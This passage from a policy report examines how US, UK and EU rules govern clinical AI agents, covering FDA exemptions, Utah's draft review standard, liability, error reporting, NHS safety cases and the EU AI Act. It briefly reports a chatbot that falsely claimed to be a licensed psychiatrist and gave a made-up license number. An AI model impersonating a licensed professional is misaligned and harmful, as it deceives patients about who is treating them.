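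The recommending agent is legally safest if it gives the doctor several options and the reasons for each. According to CITI Program, a provider of compliance training, the FDA's examples of exempt software include order sets and tools that match a patient's record to guidelines. These tools inform a clinician's judgment without directing it. Lisinopril has several reasonable replacements, so if an agent names only losartan, its developer could not easily claim that losartan was the only appropriate option.

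The acting agent doesn't qualify because no clinician receives its advice before it takes effect. An agent that advises patients directly doesn't qualify either, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals. The FDA states that its existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. Hinge Health's assistant therefore could not use this exemption for clinical advice to members, although under other policies the FDA does not actively regulate some low-risk patient software.

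### When a doctor can no longer review the basis

The review condition concerns what the software makes possible and what its maker intends, and it doesn't require proof that doctors check the output. A product can therefore meet the legal test even if its users approve dangerous mistakes. In the simulation with drafted replies, most doctors missed each planted error, although they could have compared the drafts with the patients' messages.

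A doctor can easily review the agent's recommendation about the cough if the screen shows the patient's message, the date she started lisinopril and the relevant guideline. Review gets harder as the agent does more work. An agent in PhysicianBench made about 27 tool calls per consultation. A doctor who sees a one-paragraph recommendation with three links can check those three sources, but can't tell from them whether the agent overlooked a kidney test in the chart.

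A written explanation from the model only partly helps, because it may not match the computation that produced the advice. A vendor could argue that doctors can judge the explanation as they would a colleague's, by asking whether the argument fits the patient. That seems reasonable for a simple case with all the facts on the screen, but much less convincing when the doctor would have to repeat the agent's search to find what is missing.

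Workload can also make full review impossible. If it takes three minutes to check a recommendation properly and a doctor receives 30 an hour, the doctor can check at most 20 and would have to rely on the software for the other ten. A product team could measure this before launch by planting errors and counting how many of them doctors catch with the normal screen and time limit.

### The FDA and agents that prescribe

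By this reasoning, Doctronic's renewal agent would have trouble qualifying for the exemption, because it questions patients directly and, in the later phases of the pilot, its renewals take effect before a doctor reviews them. Utah's agreement relaxes state licensing rules for the company but cannot waive federal device law.

Doctronic could argue that a renewal is administrative, which would make its agent more like scheduling software. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen agreed with Utah's medical board that each renewal is a clinical decision. If they are right, the agent has a medical purpose and looks more like a device.

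The FDA's general policy does not settle the status of the Utah agents. *AI in Clinical Medicine*, the State of Utah's slides on the medical board's work, lists a related gap, the lack of regulatory categories for software that behaves like a supervised or partly independent practitioner.

On August 18, 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess risk, test products before sale and monitor them afterward. It had received hundreds of comments by November, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). The American Medical Association has proposed oversight that depends on risk.

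One idea under discussion is to judge AI devices by their "competency". Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts doubt the FDA's authority over devices able to do a doctor's work, and expect confusion between regulators. For example, states test and license the people who prescribe, while the FDA reviews products for a stated use. If both claimed authority over an AI agent that prescribes, they could set different tests for it, or each could assume the other had tested it.

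The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). A draft isn't binding, so a company that launches an agent in 2027 may have to decide for itself whether the agent is a device.

### The end of model cards

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary for their makers, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programs. From January 2025, a certified system that offered a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, had to give users 31 facts about the tool. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a post on a blog about medical AI, describes this "model card" as including who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its training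 data, its known limits and how well it performed. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

The HTI-5 rule, which ONC finalized on October 26, 2026, ends both duties on December 28. The original proposal would have cut 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria. The final rule cuts 14 and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). ONC dropped many of its planned cuts but kept the one that ends these duties, although Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed it.

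The California Department of Justice (2026) answered ONC's four main reasons in a letter to the federal health department:

| ONC's reason | California's answer |
|---|---|
| Most clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards, and no public evidence shows that anyone has | Hospitals told state investigators that they know little about vendors' models and rely on vendors' assurances |
| The expected savings and benefits have not appeared | Providers want the information, so ONC should improve the cards |
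| Other companies that sell similar AI have no such duty | Nearly all hospitals use certified systems, so the standard influences the whole industry |
| Fewer requirements will encourage innovation | Trustworthy tools spread faster, and hospitals will now carry the burden |

ONC is probably right that few doctors open a model card while treating a patient. California's letter cites a Coalition for Health AI survey in which about 90 percent of more than 150 responses rated transparency as important. This doesn't refute ONC's claim, because people who consider transparency important may still not use model cards. The respondents were also members of the coalition, which promotes model cards.

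But bedside use is a poor measure of the cards' value. As Nonalgorithmic argues, their main readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor tools. One committee that reads a card carefully can protect thousands of patients. California's letter describes an algorithm, studied in *Science* in 2019, that used past health costs to estimate who needed extra care. Because Black patients had less access to care, less was spent on them, and the algorithm underestimated their needs. A buyer who knew that the tool predicted costs would at least have had a reason to ask about this problem.

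ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule, but much decision support is exempt from FDA review. To keep the exemption, a vendor must let clinicians review the basis of each recommendation, so some information will remain available. It may not be what a buyer needs, because knowing why a tool suggested losartan for one patient doesn't reveal how often its suggestions are wrong. The nondiscrimination rule requires providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which tools use factors such as race, sex or age, and California argues that this will be harder without the cards.

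The government expects HTI-5 to save $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, gives the calculation behind this figure, which assumes savings of $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7 percent:

$108.1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ $1.54 billion

That estimate covers the whole rule, so only part of the savings comes from ending model cards. It also counts savings for developers, and a fair comparison would subtract what hospitals spend to get the same facts. This duplicated work could quickly reduce the savings. For example, if 3,000 hospitals each spent $10,000 a year on it (both figures are hypothetical), the cost would be $30 million a year.

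The old disclosure duty never applied to companies outside the certification program, so a hospital that bought an agent from a startup had to question the startup itself. It will now have to question the maker of its record system too. A large hospital chain can write the 31 facts into a purchase contract and require an update whenever the model changes, but a small rural hospital may have little power to demand these terms. Any hospital buying an agent should also ask which tools the agent can call, who can change its instructions, and how often it completed whole tasks correctly in tests.

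These questions will become more pressing if ONC's other plans succeed. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC writes that it wants future standards to "move beyond read-only interactions" and mentions a protocol that connects language models to other software. Agents could then change records in certified systems more easily, at the same time as hospitals lose a standard source of information about the AI those systems supply.

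### Utah's three classes of clinical AI

On November 24, 2026, Utah's AI office published draft language for a law on clinical AI, which it wrote with State Representative Dave Shallenberger for the 2027 legislative session. The office calls the text "not set in stone" and has asked for comments. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains the draft's main sections.

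The draft sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides:

- An assistive system drafts notes or suggests diagnoses, and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider makes an "affirmative decision".
- A directive system follows a protocol approved in advance, and a provider reviews each clinical action only after the system has taken it.
- An integrated autonomous system can diagnose patients, treat them or prescribe drugs with no meaningful review.

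Directive and autonomous systems could operate in Utah only under a temporary agreement with the state, like the one Doctronic has. The agreement could not waive malpractice liability.

Much depends on the definition of meaningful review. A licensed provider must evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient, and must have the authority to change or reject it. The draft excludes five practices:

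| Practice that does not count | Example |
|---|---|
| Checking only a sample of outputs | A doctor reads 10 percent of the month's renewals |
| Checking after the output has reached the patient | A doctor reviews a renewal the day after the pharmacy fills it |
| Confirming only that the system ran or the form is complete | A nurse checks that no field is blank |
| Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it | A reply goes out in two hours unless the doctor cancels it |
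| Reviewing with too many outputs, too little time or too little information | A doctor approves 40 renewals in ten minutes without seeing any lab results |

By this standard, the prior review in the first phase of Doctronic's pilot could count, but the retrospective review in the second phase and the sampled review in the third would not. Even the first-phase review could fall short for some patients, because the doctor sees only what the agent gathered.

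The last row of the table is the most useful because it covers reviews that are mainly a formality. Under it, a product's class can depend on staffing. An agent that drafts renewals is assistive in a clinic where a doctor has three minutes for each one. If the clinic triples the doctor's queue, the same software may become autonomous, and the clinic would then need a state agreement to use it. A vendor can't prevent this through design alone, although it could report review times or withhold the next draft once the queue gets too long.

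Enforcing this part would be difficult without records of how long reviews take, and the results of those reviews matter too. In Texas, software in Medicare's prior authorization pilot approved 62 percent of requests, and the share rose to 84 percent after clinicians reviewed the rest, according to Nonalgorithmic's post on model cards. The reviewers approved about 58 percent of the requests that the software had not (22 of every 38). They could still have been wrong in some cases, but they clearly weren't just repeating the software's decisions.

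### Six questions for each tool

The draft would require a hospital to answer six questions in writing for every clinical AI tool it runs. The state would enforce this through the hospital's license. For the refill agent in the hypothetical clinic, the answers might be:

| Question | Example of an answer |
|---|---|
| Which version is running? | Model build of November 9, with version 14 of the instructions |
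| Which class is it? | Assistive |
| Which patients is it for? | Adults renewing a drug that the clinic already prescribes |
| Who may act on its output, and when must a clinician review or overrule it? | A clinic doctor signs every order, and must order overdue blood tests |
| Who hears about a failure? | The medical director and the vendor, within 24 hours |
| Who answers a lawyer's letter? | The clinic's lawyer, with help that the vendor's contract guarantees |

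This information is easy to write down, and a hospital that can't provide it probably shouldn't be running the tool. Keeping it current is harder, because the version changes with every update and someone has to notice if doctors start using the agent for children or for drugs prescribed elsewhere. The draft also bars hospitals from requiring use of a tool as a condition of employment, which should make it easier for a doctor to refuse a bad one.

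### Liability under the draft

Under the draft, neither using AI nor choosing not to use it would by itself breach the standard of care. A clinician who acts on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard if nothing the system displayed could reasonably have revealed the error. A patient's lawyer could defeat the presumption by showing that a reasonable provider would have caught the error.

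This seems fair to a doctor who receives a polished but wrong recommendation and has no practical way to check it, but it could create a bad incentive. If the agent displays the patient's high potassium beside its recommendation, the doctor should have noticed it, so the doctor has a better defense when the agent leaves the result out, even though that product is more dangerous. The draft limits this problem by not protecting the hospital or the developer in the same way, so a patient could still sue over the choice of a system that hides important facts.

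The rules are stricter for systems that act before a clinician reviews their work. Whoever controls such a system could face a malpractice suit like any other health care provider. Controllers include the developer and anyone with the authority or practical ability to configure, direct or disable the system. A hospital that sets an agent's limits and can turn it off might therefore count as a controller.

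A patient could recover the full award from any one controller. Suppose a court awards $1 million for a harmful prescription, and the startup that made the agent has only $200,000 left. The patient could collect the remaining $800,000 from the hospital, if it is also a controller. This protects the patient and gives hospitals a strong reason to check a vendor's finances and insurance. It may also discourage hospitals from joining pilots. A hospital might even give up its ability to turn an agent off to avoid liability, which would be unfortunate.

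### Other states and a federal proposal

Legislators in 34 states had introduced 250 bills on health AI by about mid-2026, according to an American Medical Association count cited in RSM's *Health care industry trend watch* (2026). Few of the laws already in force define review as precisely as Utah's draft does.

A Maine law from April 2026 limits licensed mental health professionals to using AI for administrative work and some supplementary tasks, Holland & Knight (2026) report. They may not use it to make treatment decisions, conduct therapeutic communication or interact with patients independently, and they must get consent before an AI tool records a session. Utah, by contrast, lets Legion Health's agent renew prescriptions for psychiatric drugs as a test. Maine's law avoids the risk that such an agent will miss suicidal thoughts, but it will produce no evidence on whether an agent could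 shorten the wait for a refill.

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires clinics that send patients clinical messages written by generative AI to include a notice saying so and explain how to reach a person. The notice isn't required if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message. This exemption gives clinics a reason to have doctors review drafts, but a quick glance may let a clinic omit the notice without making the message any safer. The state's attorney general has also warned that using AI to draft erroneous notes, messages or orders could violate existing California law.

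Pennsylvania used its existing licensing law against Character.AI, a chatbot company. Baker Donelson's *AI Governance in Health Care* reports that one of the company's chatbots falsely claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up license number. A state doesn't need an AI law to act in such a case. The law is less clear when an agent identifies itself as software but does a doctor's work.

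Some proposals would make such agents easier to sell. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft bill that a member submitted to ALEC, a network of state legislators, would recognize autonomous AI as a type of health care provider. Utah's draft would treat those who control an autonomous system as providers, but mainly so that patients can sue them.

Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, released a discussion draft called the PATIENT AI Act on October 29, 2026. Comments closed on December 1. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft would set up a trial in which Medicare pays for AI that does clinical work independently. Utah's draft would allow such systems only under a state agreement. Medicare payment would give companies a much stronger reason to build them. Medicare could also require companies to report errors and patient outcomes as a condition of payment, information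 Utah has struggled to get from its small pilots.

### Hospitals, developers and insurers

In most states, the health care provider is still liable when an AI tool contributes to a patient's injury, Brian Anderson told *Newsweek*'s AI Health Summit. Anderson heads the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) quotes him describing "a standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over who will control agents and be responsible for them. Hospitals especially fear that an agent could leave their protected systems and expose patients' data.

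Developers and hospitals both have a point. A developer doesn't know how a hospital will connect its model, which records the agent can open, or whether anyone reviews its orders. The hospital can't see how the developer trained the model and may not hear about an update that changes its behavior. The American Medical Association argues that responsibility should go to the party best placed to understand a risk and prevent harm.

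For the renewal agent, responsibility under that principle would depend on the mistake. The developer is best placed to find the problem if an update makes the model ignore potassium results, while the hospital is best placed to find it if the hospital gives the agent an outdated copy of the chart. A doctor who sees a dangerous result and signs anyway is responsible for that decision. But many injuries will involve more than one of these failures, so a contract should settle in advance how the parties will share the cost. It should also guarantee the hospital access to the agent's logs, because without them the hospital may be unable to show which failure came first.

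Doctronic has obtained malpractice insurance, which Anderson sees as a possible sign that technology companies will accept shared liability. With this insurance, an injured patient may have someone to collect from besides a doctor. But insurance pays only up to its limit and usually only for claims the policy covers, and having it doesn't establish who was at fault. The policy's value also depended on Doctronic's terms of service, which is presumably why Utah's AI office asked the company to remove a malpractice disclaimer.

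### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

A doctor can also face a lawsuit for rejecting an AI's advice when it was right. Researchers at Brown University asked 652 adults to read a malpractice case about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. The AI in this study read images, so it was neither a language model nor an agent. Nonalgorithmic gives the results in its post on Utah's draft:

| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
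|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| An AI had flagged the bleed, and half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

The AI's warning made jurors harsher, but telling them about its false alarms seems to have removed that effect. Telling them probably didn't make them more lenient than they would have been without AI. The difference between 56.3 and 48.8 percent is inconclusive because, even if the 652 people were split into only three equal groups, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 9 points.

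In another study by members of the same team, about 75 percent of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan once, after seeing the AI's flag. The share was 53 percent when the radiologist had also read the scan before seeing the flag. Forming a judgment before looking at the AI's may therefore help a doctor in court, besides reducing automation bias.

These results may not carry over to agents. Jurors may find it harder to judge whether a doctor should have noticed a missing blood test in a long chart than a brain bleed on a scan. The studies also concern doctors who overruled a correct AI, while the more common worry with drafts is that doctors will approve one that is wrong. And real jurors hear experts from both sides and deliberate together.

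The studies suggest that hospitals should keep records of false alarms. If a log shows only that an agent warned about a patient and the doctor dismissed the warning, the doctor looks careless. If it also shows that 97 of the last 100 such warnings were wrong, a jury may view the doctor's decision more favorably, but may also ask why the hospital kept using the agent.

### Which errors someone must report

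No single US system collects errors made by AI agents in health care. The duty to report depends on whether the software is a device, whether it exposed data, and whether a state agreement applies.

| Event | Who must report it |
|---|---|
| A regulated device may have caused a death | The manufacturer tells the FDA, usually within 30 days. The hospital tells the FDA and the manufacturer within 10 working days. |
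| A regulated device may have caused a serious injury | The manufacturer tells the FDA, usually within 30 days. The hospital tells the manufacturer within 10 working days. |
| A regulated device malfunctions in a way that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again | The manufacturer tells the FDA. The hospital may report voluntarily. |
| Exempt software contributes to an injury | Nobody, under the device rules |
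| An agent exposes patient data | The hospital follows HIPAA's breach rules |
| An agent in a Utah pilot harms a patient | The company tells the state, on terms that differ between pilots |

Because exempt decision-support software isn't a device, the FDA may receive no reports even if an agent repeatedly recommends a drug that harms patients with kidney disease. The same is true of some software that gives a single recommendation, because the FDA has chosen not to enforce the device rules against it. State rules on serious hospital errors may apply, but they weren't designed to identify the software involved.

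Near misses are even less visible. If an agent opens the wrong Maria Garcia's chart and a doctor notices and corrects the draft, the doctor has prevented an injury, but the hospital usually has no duty to report the error to anyone outside. Another hospital may learn about the problem only when its own doctor misses it. Utah's slides on clinical AI list the lack of standard reporting for near misses and adverse events as a gap.

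ECRI, a nonprofit that studies the safety of medical technology, collects voluntary reports of errors and near misses from health care organizations, whether or not the FDA regulates the product. Federal law keeps reports to its patient safety organization confidential and largely prevents lawyers from using them in malpractice suits, which makes it easier for hospitals to admit mistakes. The patient's chart does not get this protection. ECRI can also see patterns that no single hospital would. If ten hospitals each report a wrong-chart error involving the same agent, the cause is probably the product rather than user carelessness.

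Voluntary reports can't measure how often an agent fails, because ECRI doesn't know how many errors go unreported or how many tasks the agent completed. ECRI also can't order a company to fix its product. Staff can report an AI error only if they know AI was involved, and they may not know this if the record doesn't label the agent's work.

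## Rules in the United Kingdom and the European Union

Before launch, a company that sells an agent to the NHS in England normally has to explain in writing how the agent could harm patients and why the remaining risk is acceptable. This applies even to agents that are not medical devices. The European Union requires similar documents mainly for products that need outside approval, and in 2026 it postponed the AI rules that matter most to health agents.

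### The two NHS safety standards

DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 to the hospitals, general practices and other care organizations that deploy it. Both standards use three terms:

- A clinical safety officer is a registered clinician, trained in risk management, who oversees the safety work and approves the documents.
- A hazard log lists each way the product could harm a patient, with the causes, the controls and the risk that remains.
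- A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting.

NHS England's *Clinical Safety* requires suppliers to provide a risk management plan, a safety case report, and a log that tracks each hazard from detection to monitoring.

The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells adopters to check that the developer meets DCB0129, assess the risks of their own deployment, and reject a product that falls short. A hospital needs its own assessment because the developer doesn't know how legible the hospital's scanned letters are or who is on duty when the agent escalates a case.

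### A wrong follow-up in the hazard log

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to read doctors' letters and book follow-up X-rays for patients who have had pneumonia. The X-ray checks that the lung has cleared, because pneumonia can hide a tumor. British doctors often write six weeks as "6/52" and six months as "6/12". The agent misreads a blurred "6/52" as "6/12" and books the X-ray about 20 weeks late.

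| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The agent books a follow-up X-ray for the wrong date |
| Cause | It misreads the interval in the letter |
| Possible harm | Doctors find a lung cancer about 20 weeks late |
| Severity | Major: one patient could die or be permanently disabled |
| Likelihood without controls | Medium |
| Initial risk | 3 out of 5 |
| Maker's control | A fixed rule reads the interval separately and sends any mismatch to a clerk |
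| Hospital's control | A weekly report lists pneumonia patients with no X-ray booked within eight weeks, and a nurse checks their letters |
| Likelihood with both controls | Very low |
| Remaining risk | 2 out of 5 |

The scores come from a grid, common in NHS templates, that combines five levels of severity with five levels of likelihood. A risk with a score of 3 is tolerable only if reducing it further is impractical.

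To choose the likelihood, the team could estimate how often the harm would occur. It could assume that the agent books 2,500 of these X-rays a year and misreads 1 percent of the letters, that 1 in 50 of the affected patients has cancer, and that each control catches 80 percent of the errors that reach it.

| Controls | Wrong bookings a year | Late cancer diagnoses | Likelihood | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
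| None | 25 | One every 2 years | Medium | 3 |
| Maker's rule | 5 | One every 10 years | Low | 3 |
| Both controls | 1 | One every 50 years | Very low | 2 |

The maker's rule prevents four out of five errors, but the score stays at 3 because "medium" and "low" have the same score for major harm on the grid. A log should therefore include the estimates as well as the scores. The estimates also need evidence. The maker would have to test about 1,500 letters without a wrong booking to show, by the rule of three, that its rule keeps the error rate below 1 in 500.

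The last row may be optimistic, because the two controls can fail on the same letters. The weekly report will list the patient even if the letter is blurred, but the nurse then has to read the same blurred "6/52".

Safehand, a company that trains clinical safety staff, says in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6* (2026) that the headings "Initial Clinical Risk" and "Existing Controls" in NHS England's log template cause widespread confusion. If the hospital already ran the weekly report before it bought the agent, one team might count the report when scoring the initial risk and another might not, which would make their logs hard to compare.

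A complete log also covers mistakes by staff. For a tool like Annie, one entry should be that a reviewer saves the uncorrected draft.

### Standards from 2018

The standards have not yet been revised for agents. The current versions date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England held a public consultation from June 29 to September 11, 2026, which it announced in *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, and plans to publish its findings before it revises the standards.

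Eleven focus groups met in 2025 to prepare for the review. All wanted the standards to remain mandatory and found important gaps, including in the governance of AI. NHS England also notes that developers now release small changes continuously instead of delivering one finished system. This is a particular problem for agents, because a safety case written for one model may not hold for the next.

Health and care bodies must "have regard to" standards such as DCB0129, which generally means that they need a good reason to depart from them. The AI and Digital Regulations Service describes DCB0129 as "legally required", which overstates this duty. Newer laws have allowed the government to demand compliance from health organizations since July 2025 and from IT suppliers since February 2026. NHS England expects these powers to be used for future versions of the standards. The focus groups considered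 current enforcement too weak.

### The National Commission's recommendations

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates drugs and medical devices in the UK, set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its report on September 10, 2026, with 44 recommendations.

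The most relevant proposal for agents is staged authorization. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares it to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars in Britain. A new model would start under close supervision and tight guardrails, and would get fuller authorization after performing safely with real patients. Utah's pilots work in much the same way, so Britain would also have to decide how many cases each stage needs.

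The commissioners had discussed agents specifically at an earlier meeting. Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* (2026) summarizes minutes in which they welcomed the idea of basing the rules on how independently an agent acts. They also advised that agents, like health professionals, should demonstrate competence before taking on riskier work. The commissioners were commenting on a discussion paper, so their advice carries less weight than a formal recommendation. The comparison with professionals is also limited, because an agent's model may be replaced within a month, while a doctor's competence probably won't change much in that time.

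Supervision can also become a formality. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a comment from the University of Cambridge, warns that a person may remain nominally responsible for a decision the system has in practice already made. It recommends protecting human judgment by limiting the actions an AI can take.

The commission wants continuous monitoring of products already in use instead of a single approval. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* lists more regular performance reports, a process for makers to report declining performance, and improvements to the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and staff report problems with medicines and devices. The public could search for a device's safety record, and the MHRA could fine companies that break the law.

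Hospitals would have to do much of the monitoring. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, the commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor at the necessary scale.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare agreed early on that unclear liability was a "significant blocker" to the use of AI in health care, according to its *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. In its report, the commission proposes sharing responsibility among makers, health care providers, professionals and regulators. Purchase contracts would specify which risk controls each side must maintain, so that frontline staff aren't left responsible for everything after launch. The commission also asks the health department to bring organizations together to make sure patients who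 receive substandard care can get redress.

In Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*, Medical Protection, which defends doctors against claims, welcomed the commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for risks they can't realistically manage. But it was disappointed that the commission's report made no specific recommendations on product liability law.

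This omission matters because a contract between a hospital and a vendor doesn't usually give an injured patient a claim against the vendor. The EU has gone further with a new directive that treats software as a product, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026. An injured patient could then seek compensation from an agent's maker without proving negligence, but would still have to show that the agent was defective and caused the injury.

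In England, NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS, has published guidance on how its compensation schemes work when AI is involved.

### The government's plan and HSSIB's response

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, 2026, in MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Patient Safety Learning's *UK Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026) gives the main steps:

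- By the end of December 2026, the MHRA is to publish draft guidance on managing changes to AI devices.
- By spring 2027, the government is to publish a timetable for all 44 recommendations and say who is responsible for each.
- During 2027, the MHRA will consult on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them.

The MHRA has opened applications for the third phase of AI Airlock, a program in which companies and regulators test ways of overseeing AI devices. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that this phase will focus on monitoring devices after launch.

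Accepting a recommendation doesn't change the law. For example, the government has promised only to explore staged authorization. Its commitment on redress is to work with partners to improve it, according to *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (Robinson, 2026). A company launching an agent in early 2027 will probably have to follow the existing rules.

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety problems in England, supported the commission's approach. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (Taylor, 2026) quotes HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, who endorsed shared responsibility with clear lines of accountability. She also welcomed the proposal that the MHRA advise makers on human factors, meaning how people work with a product. HSSIB has begun its own investigation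 into AI scribes in hospitals because their effects on patient safety are not fully understood.

### When an AI scribe is a device

According to recent MHRA guidance quoted by HTN, a scribe is not a medical device if it is intended only to transcribe or summarize conversations, draft letters, or suggest codes for a clinician to review. This is more lenient than the April 2025 guidance in which NHS England said that summarizing with generative AI would probably make a scribe a medical device.

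An AI scribe that records a patient's cough and drafts a letter about it is therefore not regulated as a medical device. If it also suggests that lisinopril caused the cough, it is helping with a diagnosis and is probably a device. The wording is less clear about a scribe that suggests codes to an administrator instead of a clinician.

A scribe that isn't a device still has to meet the NHS safety standards. NHS England's 2025 guidance tells organizations to carry out the DCB0160 assessment and make sure staff check the output. Accurx, which sells a scribe to the NHS, told Healthcare Management that clinicians sign off every note and that the company reviews a random sample each month. The company can use that sample to estimate how many errors get past the clinicians.

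### How EU device law and the AI Act combine

The EU's Medical Device Regulation sorts products into classes by risk. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Makers of products in class IIa or above need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organization that governments authorize to assess products. Makers can certify most class I software themselves. In the UK, many AI products are self-declared class I devices, and the commission concluded that some may need more oversight.

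The AI Act builds on these classes. An AI system that is a medical device and needs a notified body's assessment is "high-risk". The Act also lists some uses that are high-risk whether or not device law applies to them. A device's maker goes through one assessment that covers both laws and can keep a single set of technical documents.

| Agent | Device law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Books appointments by phone | Not a device | Patients must know they are talking to AI |
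| Recommends a blood pressure drug to a doctor | Class IIa or higher | High-risk rules from August 2, 2028 |
| Decides for a public insurer who is eligible for care | Not a device | High-risk rules from December 2, 2027 |
| Sorts emergency patients by urgency | Usually a device | High-risk by name, so probably from December 2, 2027 |

These dates reflect the 2026 amendments. The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for devices. The duty to tell people they are dealing with AI has applied since August 2, 2026. Duties on companies that make general-purpose language models began in August 2025.

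Agents that recommend treatment are still regulated during the delay, because device law already applies to them. The AI Act's role could shrink further, since the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to take medical devices out of the Act's direct high-risk rules and rely mainly on device law. A product team planning for 2028 should check whether the Parliament and member states have adopted that proposal.

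### Risk management, logs and human oversight

The high-risk rules divide the work between the maker, which the Act calls the provider, and the organization using the system.

| Duty | Maker | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Identify foreseeable risks, including misuse, reduce them, and test against limits set in advance, throughout the product's life | Follow the instructions, monitor the system and report risks |
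| Logging | Build in automatic records of events, and keep those it controls for at least six months | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Assign people with the training, authority and support to do so |

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for some errors. If an agent books an X-ray for six months ahead instead of six weeks, nobody may notice until the patient arrives, and the log could be gone by then. A hospital should keep logs for at least as long as an agent's mistakes could go unnoticed.

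The Act names automation bias and requires the maker to help overseers stay aware of it. Awareness may not be enough, since wrong AI advice misled even the trained physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues.

### When the model changes

Suppose a company has a certificate for an agent that recommends blood pressure drugs, and its supplier releases a new version of the underlying language model. Under the AI Act, the company needs a new assessment if switching to that version is a "substantial modification". A change is substantial if the company didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the agent's compliance with the Act or changes the agent's intended purpose.

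The maker can therefore plan for updates in its original documents, which might require a new model to pass the same 2,000 test cases, miss no dangerous drug interactions, and run silently for two weeks before release. An update within that plan may not need a new assessment under the Act, but an update that lets the agent treat children would need one if the certificate covered only adults. Separately, device law requires the maker to tell its notified body about planned substantial changes, and the maker may need approval before releasing them.

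The maker remains responsible for an agent even when another company changed the underlying model. The maker should buy access to a fixed version of the model and switch versions only after testing, because an unannounced update could alter a certified product. A hospital can also take on the maker's duties by substantially modifying a high-risk agent, for example by rewriting its instructions to cover a new group of patients.

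Under the transition rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the new requirements begin generally has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A company might therefore rush to launch before the requirements begin, then put off a significant design change that would make its agent safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

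In the UK, the commission found that current device law doesn't easily allow the frequent updates that AI models need. The MHRA's draft guidance on changes is meant to address this.

### A written safety argument before launch

UK and EU rules differ most for software that isn't a medical device. Under DCB0129, even the agent that books X-rays needs a safety case before an NHS hospital uses it. Neither the EU's device law nor the AI Act would normally require one for that agent. However, an EU company whose agent recommends drugs must produce a risk analysis, test results and clinical evidence, which together amount to much the same thing as a safety case.

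The United States has no general requirement of this kind. Makers of regulated devices must document their risk management, but a company can launch an agent without a written safety argument if the agent only schedules visits or meets the FDA's criteria for exempt decision support. A hospital can still require one in its contract.

A safety case gives a buyer specific claims to test. A hospital that doubts that the fixed rule catches 80 percent of misread letters can test it on 200 of its own worst scans. But a safety case doesn't make an agent safe, and one that nobody reads may only create false confidence.
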